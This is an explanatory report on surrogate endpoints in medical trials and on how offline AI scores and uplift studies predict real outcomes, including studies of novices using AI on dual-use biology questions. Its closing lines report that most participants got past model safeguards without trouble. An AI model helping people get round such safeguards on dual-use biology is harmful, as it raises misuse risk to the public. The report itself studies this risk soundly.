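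Bone density was also a misleading surrogate for fractures in trials of sodium fluoride. Postmenopausal women with less dense bones break them more often, and fluoride makes bone denser. In a four-year trial, 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and a previous spinal fracture took calcium with either 75 mg of fluoride a day or a placebo. With fluoride, median density rose by 35% in the lower spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone. But the women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures, against 136 on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere, against 24. Only 135 women finished the trial, which makes the exact figures less reliable. The broad result still held up when Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues (2000) reviewed the trials together in *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis*. They found no reduction in spinal fractures,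 and more fractures elsewhere as the dose increased.

A density scan measures how much mineral a bone contains. Bone strength also depends on where the mineral is and how well the body lays it down. Fluoride increased the spongy bone inside the spine, but density in the shaft of the forearm, which is mostly hard outer bone, fell by 4%. The researchers also suspected that the new bone was weak.

Although bone density failed as a surrogate for fluoride's effects, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) formally qualified it for osteoporosis trials in December 2025, after an effort that began in 2013, according to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025). Density scans can still miss some of a drug's effects on bone. Bisphosphonates, a common type of osteoporosis drug, raise bone density but also the risk of an unusual kind of fracture, according to *Artificial intelligence surrogates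 for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026).

### One surrogate in two cancers

Cancer researchers often measure progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows or the patient dies. The Institute for Progress reports that this measure predicts overall survival very well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. The FDA approved bevacizumab, a drug that restricts the blood supply to tumours, for breast cancer based on progression-free survival. It later withdrew the approval after follow-up trials found no effect on how long patients lived.

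A likely reason for the difference is how long patients live after the tumour grows. Survival is the time before progression plus the time after it. Suppose a drug delays progression by three months. If patients usually die soon after progression, there is little time for anything to cancel the gain, and most of it will show up in survival. If they usually live for another two years and try several more treatments, the gain could easily disappear. For instance, patients in the control group may get the new drug later, or patients who have already had it may respond less well to their next treatment.

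Buyse and colleagues list such changes of treatment among the reasons a surrogate can predict individual patients' survival but fail to predict a drug's effect on survival. Researchers have also proposed biological explanations, such as a drug acting differently on the original tumour than on its spread. Buyse and colleagues consider these explanations possible, but say that trial data cannot prove them and that the discrepancy can arise without them.

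### Why viral load and blood pressure held up

Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, has been one of medicine's most successful surrogates. Regulators have relied on it to approve HIV drugs since the 1990s. HIV causes AIDS by destroying immune cells, mainly CD4 cells, and the drugs work by stopping the virus from multiplying. Viral load therefore measures the cause of the disease, which is also what the drugs act on. The drugs can have side effects that viral load doesn't capture, but nearly all of their benefit has to come from suppressing the virus.

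The number of CD4 cells in the blood also seemed a good surrogate, since patients die when they have too few. It comes later in the causal chain than viral load and has a worse record. DeMets describes a trial that compared two early drugs, ddI and ddC, in 467 patients. After two months, CD4 counts favoured ddI by 20 cells. By the end, 100 patients on ddI had died (43%) and 88 on ddC (35%). The difference in deaths could be due to chance (P = 0.07), but the early CD4 result did not predict it. Confidence in viral load has since grown so much that Hsiao and colleagues used it as the true endpoint in an example where CD4 count was the surrogate.

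High blood pressure damages the arteries that supply the brain, so it is on the causal path to a stroke. Several types of drug lower it by acting on the kidneys, the hormones or the artery walls, and they have different side effects. Since all these types prevent strokes, the benefit probably comes from the lower pressure rather than from another property of one drug. HDL had no such evidence behind it when ILLUMINATE began, although the biological argument for it would have sounded about as good.

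### Four ways for a surrogate to fail

In 1996, the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets drew causal diagrams that are still the usual way to classify these failures. DeMets reprints them in the slides. The diagrams show four departures from the ideal case, in which the treatment affects the true endpoint only by changing the surrogate.

**The surrogate is off the causal path.** The disease produces both the surrogate and the true endpoint, but the surrogate doesn't affect the true endpoint. A treatment can then improve the surrogate without helping anyone. HDL cholesterol is probably an example, and the extra heartbeats in CAST may be another, if they were mostly a sign of how badly the heart attack had damaged the heart.

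**The surrogate is on only one of several paths to the outcome.** The treatment acts on that path but not the others, so patients benefit less than the surrogate suggests. High blood sugar damages the arteries of people with diabetes, but so do high blood pressure, high cholesterol and smoking. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming explain in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that outcomes such as survival reflect many factors at once, which reduces the effect that any one treatment can have on them.

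**The treatment acts through a path that bypasses the surrogate.** The surrogate may then show little or no effect while patients benefit. A trial of tight blood sugar control in 1,441 people with diabetes had a similar result. Early counts of microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the eye, pointed towards harm, but with longer follow-up the treated patients lost less of their sight and needed less laser surgery. The microaneurysms may have been counted too early. Either way, researchers who relied on the early counts would have abandoned a treatment that saves people's sight.

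**The treatment has effects unrelated to the disease.** These can be harmful enough to outweigh any benefit. Torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone may be an example. The drug vesnarinone shows that even an outcome patients care about can mislead in this way. A 120 mg dose relieved symptoms in people with heart failure and let them exercise more, but researchers stopped testing that dose early because 16 patients taking it had died, compared with 6 on placebo.

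All four have counterparts in uplift studies. Uplift in the laboratory overstates the danger if laboratory skill isn't what holds attackers back, or if they also lack money, materials and secrecy. It understates the danger if AI helps them in a way that the study left out. An AI system that helps programmers finish sooner might also have effects of its own, such as leaving faults in the code that take their colleagues longer to fix.

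The diagrams explain failures better than they predict them. Nobody had identified torcetrapib's fatal effect before the trial, and the investigators couldn't identify it with confidence afterwards. Dean and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a newer kind of surrogate, an AI model's prediction of a patient's future health. A model might accurately predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. But researchers can use those predictions to judge a drug only if the drug's effect on heart failure shows up in the recording, and they can't test that without data on who later developed heart failure. DeMets warns that success with one drug does not guarantee success with the next, even in the same class.

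### The surrogate paradox

In the worst failures, a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, but makes the outcomes themselves worse. Chen, Geng and Jia named this the surrogate paradox in 2007. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) summarises later work, including VanderWeele's 2013 proof that a positive association between surrogate and outcome does not guarantee that a treatment moves both in the same direction.

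The earlier example, in which a treatment cut deaths from 26% to 18%, becomes a case of the paradox once a side effect costs more than the 8 points that the better S is worth. If it adds 10 points to every treated patient's risk of death, the trial looks like this:

| | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with good S | 600 | 200 |
| Deaths among them | 120 (20%) | 20 (10%) |
| Patients with bad S | 400 | 800 |
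| Deaths among them | 160 (40%) | 240 (30%) |
| All deaths | 280 (28%) | 260 (26%) |

The share of patients with a good S still rises from 20% to 60%, and in both groups patients with a good S are 20 percentage points less likely to die than those with a bad S. A researcher who measured only S would see a large improvement in a marker that strongly predicts survival, yet the treatment causes 20 more deaths per thousand patients.

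The paradox can also arise without a side effect, if the treatment improves S in people whose outcome hardly depends on it and worsens S in people whose outcome depends on it a great deal. In the next example, the drug affects survival only by changing S, and a good S never harms anyone.

| Type of patient | Share | S without the drug → with it | Risk of death without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| S makes no difference to them | 60% | bad → good | 20% → 20% |
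| A good S protects them | 40% | good → bad | 10% → 40% |
| All patients | 100% | 40% good → 60% good | 16% → 28% |

The drug improves the surrogate S overall, and S would predict survival in each group of a trial. Among the controls, 10% of patients with a good S and 20% of those with a bad S would die. On the drug, the figures would be 20% and 40%. Deaths still rise by 12 percentage points, because the patients whose S improves don't benefit from the improvement.

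Average uplift can mislead in the same way. Most volunteers in a biology study would never attack anyone. If AI helps a few highly motivated people and confuses everyone else, average uplift could be zero or negative while the danger increases.

### Ruling the paradox out

Hsiao and colleagues discuss three conditions, which Wang and Taylor proposed in 2002, that together exclude the paradox. For a surrogate where higher values are better, they are:

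1. The treatment shifts the whole distribution of S upwards. Whatever cut-off we choose, at least as large a share of treated patients as of controls is above it.
2. Patients with a higher S do at least as well, on average, as patients with a lower S.
3. At every level of S, treated patients do at least as well, on average, as untreated patients.

The proof takes one line. Let μ<sub>1</sub>(s) be the average outcome of treated patients whose surrogate has the value s, and μ<sub>0</sub>(s) the same for untreated patients, with outcomes scored so that higher is better. Let S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>0</sub> be the surrogate with and without treatment, and let E stand for the average over patients. The effect of the treatment on the true endpoint is then

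E[μ<sub>1</sub>(S<sub>1</sub>)] − E[μ<sub>0</sub>(S<sub>0</sub>)] = {E[μ<sub>1</sub>(S<sub>1</sub>)] − E[μ<sub>1</sub>(S<sub>0</sub>)]} + {E[μ<sub>1</sub>(S<sub>0</sub>)] − E[μ<sub>0</sub>(S<sub>0</sub>)]}

The first pair of braces contains the gain from a better S, and conditions 1 and 2 ensure that this gain is not negative. The second contains the difference between treated and untreated patients with the same S, and condition 3 ensures that this difference is not negative. In the example with the side effect, the first part is a gain of 8 points in survival and the second is a loss of 10. Condition 3 fails both in that example and in the one without a side effect.

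These conditions are stricter than necessary. Drug C, from the discussion of the Prentice criteria, breaks condition 3 at both levels of S, yet it reduces deaths from 24.8% to 20.8%. A surrogate that fails these conditions may therefore be harmless. In 2020, Yin and colleagues found less strict conditions, which Liu and colleagues describe as sufficient and almost necessary, given what a trial can observe.

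A more serious problem is that researchers can check conditions 2 and 3 only in a study that recorded the true endpoint. To use the surrogate in a new study that didn't, they have to assume that the relationship between S and the true endpoint is exactly the same in both, which Hsiao and colleagues consider unlikely. For example, someone who had learned the relationship between bone density and fractures from other drugs would have been badly wrong about fluoride's effect on fractures.

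Hsiao and colleagues therefore ask how different the relationship would have to be in the new study for the treatment to do harm. In the original example, S alone predicts a benefit of 8 points, so the benefit disappears if treated patients at each level of S die 8 points more often than the earlier study suggests. For a surrogate with many possible values, the relationship is a curve that could change in countless ways, so they explore the possible changes by simulation.

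The method starts with an earlier study that measured both S and the true endpoint, and estimates two curves that predict the endpoint from S, one for treated patients and one for controls. It then generates several hundred pairs of slightly different curves. For each pair, it predicts the outcomes in the new study from the values of S recorded there and calculates the treatment effect. The "resilience probability" is the share of pairs that give a harmful effect, so despite its name, a low value is reassuring. The method also gives a "resilience bound", which is a low percentile of the simulated effects, and a "resilience set", which contains all the assumptions about how far the curves could move that keep the bound at or above zero.

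Hsiao and colleagues tried this on two HIV trials that compared three drugs with two. They had both CD4 counts and viral loads for 830 patients in the earlier trial, but only CD4 counts for the 352 patients in the later one. Of the simulated pairs of curves, 1.4% gave a harmful effect on viral load, and the 10th percentile of the effects was a benefit. When the curves could move much further, the 10th percentile was a harm.

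The 1.4% depends on two numbers the researchers chose, which set how far the curves can stray and how smoothly they bend. A single earlier study can't show what those numbers should be, so the 1.4% is not the probability that the third drug was harmful. The method is most useful for making the assumption explicit, because two people who disagree about a surrogate can at least say how large a change in the curves they each consider plausible. It still requires one earlier study that recorded both outcomes.

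Liu and colleagues address a problem that principal stratification also faces, which is that a trial's data are compatible with many accounts of who benefited and who was harmed. Their method relies on a surrogate only as far as is justified under the least favourable account they allow. This reliance shrinks towards zero if the surrogate and the true endpoint could be moving in opposite directions. In their simulations, this caution also made the method predict less well when the surrogate was in fact good.

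Researchers with data from many earlier trials can estimate the risk of the paradox more directly, from how often and how far the effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint have diverged. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* extends this approach to account for patients' characteristics. The calculation assumes that the effects are normally distributed across trials and that the new treatment is comparable to the earlier ones. Torcetrapib was the first drug of its kind to reach a trial of this size, so researchers had no earlier treatments to compare it with.

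## Validating a surrogate across many trials

When a new treatment does have predecessors, their trials provide a better test of a surrogate than any single trial can. Each trial estimates its treatment's effect on both the surrogate and the true endpoint. Researchers can plot one effect against the other, with a dot for each trial, and see how closely the dots follow a line. If they follow it closely, researchers can use the effect on the surrogate in the next trial to roughly predict the effect on the true endpoint.

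### One dot per trial

Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-Analysis for the Evaluation of Potential Surrogate Markers*, worked out how to validate a surrogate across many trials, using 15 trials of HIV drugs. Their surrogate was the change in CD4 count over six months, and their true endpoint was AIDS or death within two years.

In one trial, zidovudine raised CD4 counts by 56 cells compared with a placebo, and the rate of AIDS or death was 64% lower. In another, zidovudine plus zalcitabine raised counts by 28 cells compared with zidovudine alone, and the rate was 10% lower. Plotted as points, these two results fit a line quite well. A third trial compared two doses of didanosine with zidovudine. The lower dose raised counts by 22 cells, and the rate of AIDS or death was 30% lower. The higher dose raised counts by 16 cells, but the rate was 20% higher. Chance may explain part of the gap between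 the doses, since the effects on CD4 count and on AIDS or death are both estimated with error. Daniels and Hughes allowed for both errors when they fitted the line.

Write τ<sub>S</sub> for a treatment's effect on the surrogate and τ<sub>Y</sub> for its effect on the true endpoint, as before. The line is

τ<sub>Y</sub> = a + b τ<sub>S</sub> + scatter

If the slope b is zero, the surrogate is useless. If b isn't zero and there is no scatter, the surrogate predicts perfectly. The constant a should be zero, because a treatment that doesn't change a good surrogate shouldn't change the true endpoint either. Any other value means the treatments, on average, help or harm patients by some route the surrogate doesn't capture.

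This approach also uses trials that fail the Prentice criteria because the treatment had no significant effect. A large trial in which a drug raises CD4 counts a great deal but prevents no deaths is one of the most informative points on the plot.

### Two kinds of R-squared

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, put patients and trials into one model. For patient j in trial i,

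S<sub>ij</sub> = m<sub>Si</sub> + τ<sub>Si</sub> Z<sub>ij</sub> + ε<sub>Sij</sub>

T<sub>ij</sub> = m<sub>Ti</sub> + τ<sub>Yi</sub> Z<sub>ij</sub> + ε<sub>Tij</sub>

Here Z is 1 for treated patients and 0 for controls, the m's are the control group's averages, and the ε's are what is left over for each patient. Individual-level R² is the squared correlation between the two leftovers, ε<sub>S</sub> and ε<sub>T</sub>. It measures how well the surrogate predicts a patient's outcome once we know which trial and which group the patient was in. Trial-level R² is the squared correlation between τ<sub>S</sub> and τ<sub>Y</sub> across trials. (A fuller version also uses the control group's average surrogate value to predict τ<sub>Y</sub>.)

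An R² of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none, but values in between can make the prediction seem more precise than it is. A trial-level R² of 0.83 leaves 17% of the variance in τ<sub>Y</sub> unexplained. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the range of likely effects is still about 41% as wide as it would be without the surrogate. With an R² of 0.5, it is 71% as wide. These figures assume we know the regression line exactly. Molenberghs and colleagues point out that if the line was estimated from only a few trials, a larger new trial can't remove the resulting uncertainty.

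In 2006 Burzykowski and Buyse proposed a measure that takes this uncertainty into account, the surrogate threshold effect. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) defines it as the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a significant effect on the true endpoint. Researchers draw a band around the line, wide enough that it should contain 95% of new trials, and find where the edge of the band crosses zero benefit. The fall of 7.1 mm Hg that Lassere and colleagues calculated for blood pressure and stroke is one such threshold. A threshold is easier to use than an R², because a doctor can judge whether a drug is likely to lower blood pressure by that much. If the threshold is larger than any effect a real treatment could have, the surrogate has no practical use, even when R² is close to 1.

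### An example from prostate cancer

Men whose prostate cancer has spread but still responds to hormone treatment often live for years, so a trial that counts deaths can take about a decade. In *Radiographic Progression-Free Survival and Clinical Progression-Free Survival as Potential Surrogates*, Halabi, Roy and colleagues (2024) tested whether trials could measure the time until a scan shows the cancer growing, or the man dies, instead of survival time. They had individual records for 6,390 men from nine trials, which gave 13 comparisons between treatments. Median survival was 4.3 years, and the median time to the surrogate was 2.4 years.

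Among individual patients, the surrogate endpoint was strongly associated with survival. Kendall's tau, a measure of how often two rankings agree, was 0.83, so in about 92% of pairs, the man who reached the surrogate endpoint later also lived longer. Some of this agreement is automatic, because 45% of the surrogate events were deaths. The trial-level results follow, with the threshold given as a hazard ratio (the rate of events in the treated group divided by the rate among controls).

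| Trials | Trial-level R² (95% interval) | Surrogate threshold effect |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 comparisons | 0.83 (0.64 to 0.98) | 0.80 |
| Testosterone suppression alone | 0.86 (0.53 to 0.99) | 0.87 |
| With the chemotherapy drug docetaxel | 0.73 (0 to 1) | Could not be estimated |

A new treatment would therefore have to cut the rate of progression or death by at least 20% before anyone could confidently predict longer survival. Halabi and colleagues had decided in advance to require an R² above 0.75. The overall estimate meets that requirement, although its interval extends well below 0.75. They also left out each comparison in turn and predicted it from the others, and 12 of the 13 results fell within the predicted range.

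Recent hormone drugs cut the rate by 46% to 61%, far more than the threshold requires. But the drugs work differently from the treatments in most of these trials, and Halabi and colleagues limit their conclusion to trials where testosterone suppression alone is the background treatment. The surrogate is best supported for an older kind of treatment, and the researchers plan to validate it again for the newer drugs.

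Claims of validation often rest on much less evidence. The review *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* found 47 studies that declared progression-free survival a valid surrogate. Of these, only 24 reported a trial-level R² of at least 0.6, and 15 gave no quantitative argument.

### When only one kind holds

When breast cancer patients have drug treatment before surgery, the surgeon sometimes finds no cancer left. Buyse and colleagues describe an analysis of this "complete response" in 12 trials with 11,955 patients. At any given time, patients with a complete response had a 56% lower rate of relapse or death than the others. But the trial-level R² was 0.03 (95% interval 0 to 0.25), so a treatment's effect on the complete response rate was almost no help in predicting its effect on relapse and death.

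Such a gap can come from a background factor, like how aggressive the cancer is, or from later treatment. If doctors give stronger treatment after surgery to patients who still have cancer, the difference between the groups shrinks, even if a complete response does prolong life.

Schultzberg constructs an extreme case where every treatment raises the surrogate S by one or two units and affects the true endpoint only through S. A higher S is good for patients in half the trials and bad for them in the other half. The fourth Prentice condition holds exactly within every trial, but someone who knows only how much a treatment raised S can't do better than chance at guessing whether the treatment helped.

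A noisy surrogate can predict a treatment's average effect well even if it predicts individual patients' outcomes poorly. One patient's symptom score depends on the day and the interviewer, but this variation largely cancels out in an average over hundreds of patients. Suppose that treatments always change the surrogate and the true endpoint by the same amount, but everything else that affects the two scores is unrelated. The surrogate then predicts treatment effects perfectly but cannot help predict which patients in the same group will do well.

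Data from schizophrenia trials are a partial example of this. The surrogate was a 30-item symptom scale, and the true endpoint was the doctor's overall rating of improvement. Molenberghs reports a trial-level R² of 0.85 but an individual-level figure of only 0.39. The contrast depends partly on the method, because the trial-level figure fell to about 0.5 when the researchers reduced both scales to "improved" or "not improved".

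Deciding on a treatment requires the trial-level relationship. In an uplift study, AI could improve volunteers' plans without improving their laboratory work, even if volunteers who write better plans also do better in the laboratory.

### Product changes in place of trials

Schultzberg applies the same method to AI products, treating each product change as a trial. A large firm may have records of how hundreds of past changes affected both the offline score and the live outcome, many more than the number of trials available for most diseases.

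The measurements are often noisy, though, and noise makes a good surrogate look bad. Suppose that the changes to a customer support chatbot have true effects on the offline score with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that each measurement has a standard error of 1 point. The reliability of the score is the share of the observed variance that is real, which is 2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8. The true effects on customers are much smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the live experiments have a standard error of 0.3 points as well. Their reliability is 0.5. If the true trial-level R² is 0.6, the log will show

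0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team that looked at the raw log would probably give up on a useful score. Subtracting the known error variances before calculating R² corrects for the noise. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the raw R² was too low by 0.37 on average, while the corrected R² was too high by 0.03. In a single log, however, the corrected R² was typically off by about 0.17 in either direction.

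Even this correction requires a complete log. If the firm ran live experiments only on changes that had already scored well offline, the correction can subtract more variance than the log contains. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this produces an apparent R² of 1 when the true value is 0.6. Noise would be a severe problem for uplift researchers. The virus trial by Hong and colleagues had nine successes among 153 people, so it would be a very uncertain data point.

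### Release, test or stop

Once a team has estimated the line and the scatter around it, it can use a new change's offline score to calculate the probability that the change will fail to help users. The team then chooses a risk it can accept, such as 10%. It releases the change without a live experiment if the probability of no benefit is at most 10%, drops the change if the probability of any benefit is at most 10%, and otherwise runs the experiment.

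In the chatbot example, suppose the average past change raised the offline score by 0.5 points and the share of customers with a solved problem by 0.05 points. If the effects are normally distributed, a change with a measured score effect of x has a predicted live effect of

0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

percentage points, and the real effects vary around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22. When x is 2.94, the prediction is 0.28 points. That is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, which leaves a 10% chance that the real effect is zero or negative. The team can therefore release any change that raises the score by 2.94 points or more. This is a surrogate threshold effect, with a 10% risk in place of the usual 95% band.

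By the same calculation, the team can drop any change that lowers the score by 3.02 points or more. The team would release about 14% of changes and drop about 6%, so four out of five would still need a live test, even though an R² of 0.6 is respectable by medical standards. With an R² of 0.3, the threshold for release rises to 4.84 points, and with 0.9 it falls to 1.85. Adding offline test questions also helps, because it makes the score more precise.

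Adding questions makes a test's result more precise but doesn't correct for a biased grader. Many firms use an AI model to grade the answers, and it may be better at recognising good answers in one style than in another. In Schultzberg's example, a grader that is three percentage points less likely to recognise good answers from the new version makes a real improvement of 2 points look like a loss of 0.25 points.

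### Headlines and clicks

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on data from Upworthy, a media site that showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. He kept 183 independent headline changes from part of the site's archive. For the offline score, an AI model rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline told readers what they would get.

R² was only 0.023 even after correction for noise. The reliability was 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, so noise should have reduced the raw R² to about two thirds of its true value. The threshold for release at 10% risk was 134 points, which is above the top of the scale, so every change went to a live test under the rule.

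This result is weak evidence about offline scores in general. The grader gave higher scores to headlines that didn't hold back the point of the story, but holding it back can attract clicks. A score designed to predict clicks might have done better. When Schultzberg divided the changes into ten types, R² reached 0.15 for one of them, but each type had only 9 to 27 changes, too few to establish a relationship for any. The example does show that the rule can detect a poor surrogate and fall back on live tests.

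### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2019, which combines many early measurements into one prediction called a surrogate index. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, explain how it works. Researchers start with ordinary records of people whose long-term outcome is known, and fit a model h(x, s) that predicts the outcome from a person's characteristics x and early measurements s. In a new experiment, they apply the model to everyone and compare the average prediction in the two groups:

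τ<sub>Y</sub> = average of h(x, s) among the treated − average of h(x, s) among the controls

This method can use records that don't come from experiments, but researchers have to make two assumptions. The first is the fourth Prentice condition, that treatment makes no further difference to the outcome among people with the same characteristics and early measurements. The second is that early measurements predict the outcome in the experiment just as they did in the records. Using many measurements makes the Prentice assumption more plausible, since a treatment has fewer ways to affect the outcome without changing any of them. A side effect that changes the outcome but none of the measurements would still make the prediction wrong.

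The direct way to check the index is a trial-level validation that treats the index as the surrogate and compares its predictions with the long-term effects measured in past experiments. In a test on 200 experiments at Netflix, decisions based on the index mostly matched those based on the longer-term outcome, a more favourable result than the Upworthy data gave.

### Past cases of the same kind

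Netflix could run that test because it had many past experiments that measured both endpoints. A single experiment gives only the ratio between the two effects, and using that ratio to predict the next experiment means drawing a line through zero and one data point. In one example, on ovarian cancer, Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues had only four trials, so they treated the hospitals within the two larger trials as separate units. That gave them 50 units, some with as few as two patients. No comparable set of cases exists for catastrophic misuse of AI.

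The treatment effects also have to differ from trial to trial, as Burzykowski points out in slides on the method. If every treatment changes the surrogate by about the same amount, the dots form a clump and no line is visible. This may partly explain a weak result in lung cancer. In 12 trials analysed in *Pathological response in resectable non–small cell lung cancer*, complete response had a trial-level R² of only 0.10 for survival. But the rate of complete response never differed by more than ten percentage points between the groups of a trial, so the trials were a poor test of the surrogate.

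Past cases are a guide to a new one only if the new one is similar enough to them. In advanced colorectal cancer, ten older trials gave a trial-level R² of 0.98 between progression-free survival and overall survival, but a later analysis of the same surrogate in 22 trials gave 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest the difference may be due to the growing number of effective treatments available after a tumour progresses. Uplift studies could go out of date in the same way, because an hour of AI help may lead to quite different results for people who ask a chatbot questions than for people who hand the whole job to an AI agent.

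Mixing different kinds of cases can even create a correlation that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose that replacing a chatbot's underlying model usually gives large gains on both the offline score and the live outcome, while small edits to its instructions do poorly on both. Suppose also that within each kind of change, the score doesn't predict the outcome. Plotted together, the changes still form two clusters with an upward trend between them. In Schultzberg's calculation, two such groups, each with an R² of zero, have a combined R² of 0.81. Benchmarks are usually validated by comparing very different models, and he considers this an extreme case of the mistake if a firm then uses the benchmark to judge small changes.

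A release rule can exceed its error limit even when the estimate of the overall R² is accurate. In another simulation, one change in five came from a hidden group with a weaker link between score and outcome. The estimated R² was 0.34, close to the true 0.33, but 26% of the changes released under the rule failed to help, exceeding the team's 10% limit.

### Random audits

Once a team starts to act on the rule, it runs live experiments only on changes with middling scores. It can no longer learn whether the rule works, because it never finds out what happened to the changes it released for their high scores. Those changes are also the most likely to go wrong if developers learn to raise the score without improving the product.

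Schultzberg simulated a firm that considered 150 changes in each period and released about 19 of them without a live test. At first, about 6% of the released changes failed to help. Then the link between score and outcome broke down for changes with large score gains, and the failure rate rose to 31%. Monitoring the remaining live experiments detected the breakdown in only 1.7% of runs. When the firm instead ran live experiments on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have released untested, it detected the breakdown in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after the breakdown began.

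The team has to choose which changes to audit at random. If it picked the ones it had doubts about, their results would be weak evidence about the rest. An audit needn't delay a release, because the firm can keep a small share of users on the old version and compare the two groups.

Medicine has had to do the same with drugs already in use. Molenberghs reports that an estimated 500,000 Americans a year were taking encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs tested in CAST. Only that randomised trial revealed the excess deaths, because heart attack patients often die anyway and no single death appeared to be caused by the drug.

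## From benchmark scores to what people achieve in the laboratory

For the early steps between a model's test scores and real-world misuse, researchers can measure both the surrogate and the outcome. They can score an AI model alone, then give it to volunteers and see how much of its ability carries over to their answers or laboratory work. Studies have made only a handful of these comparisons, and in most of them, people with AI did much worse than the model's own scores would suggest.

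### Medical advice

Some of the best measurements concern medical advice rather than weapons. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in the UK what they would do in everyday medical situations, such as having a persistent headache. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a good answer might mention. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three AI models or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most of this control group meant a search engine or a trusted health website. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

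People with AI chose the right course of action about as often as the controls, and the overall rate was only 43%. At naming a relevant condition they did worse. The controls' odds of naming one (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times as high. Yet the models did very well when the researchers gave them the full scenario directly:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
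|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop came largely from people giving the models incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

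The second drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, so participants chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether a benchmark would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, and compared each model's score with its users' scores in the matching scenario. These scores were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% in the scenario.

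The researchers also replaced the participants with an AI model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their results in a scenario only weakly predicted whether real people would choose the right course of action, and did not predict whether they would name a relevant condition. A developer who tested a medical chatbot on simulated patients would have overestimated how well it worked for real people, and wouldn't have learned which situations they find hard.

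This counts against the proposal by Vaccaro and colleagues to predict uplift from benchmark scores, but doesn't refute it. Three models are too few to show whether a better model helps people more, and these three were about equally good at naming conditions when tested alone. The treatments in the lung cancer trials also differed too little to reveal a trend. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks, but leave open whether people using them will do better too.

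People with some training may benefit much more from the same kind of help. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students. Students with AI diagnosed 77.5% of cases correctly, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the AI group and nobody in the control group made the correct diagnosis. Medical students probably know which symptoms to pass on and can judge the replies. The cases were also hard to solve without help, whereas Bean and colleagues chose common conditions, which leave AI less room to improve on a web search. But training doesn't guarantee a benefit. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with AI did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without it, and worse than the AI alone.

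### Written questions about biology

Novices gain a lot from AI when answering difficult biology questions, which resemble the rheumatology cases more than the everyday headaches. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, people with little or no experience of biological experiments worked on eight sets of questions and coding problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, so people with AI were about three and a half times as likely to answer correctly. The paper describes them as 4.16 times as accurate, but the interval it gives for that figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio.

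Ten people without science backgrounds answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI over two months. Another 47 people, who could program, typically did one coding task each. The study has many more answers than participants, so it is better evidence about these tasks than about how novices in general would do.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virus research, novices scored 0.051 without AI and 0.277 with it. Experts without AI scored 0.222. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time.

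The models alone usually scored even higher than novices using AI. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 0.253 and the best model alone scored 0.492. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, on which people with AI scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. That exception is doubtful because a few participants found some of the questions posted online in full.

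As in the medical study, people seem not to have gotten the full benefit of the models. About 83% tried to verify the models' output, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. Someone who knows less than the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one when checking it, though checking is normally a good habit. Safeguards don't seem to have hindered participants much, since about 90% of those with AI gave no sign of having trouble getting past them.

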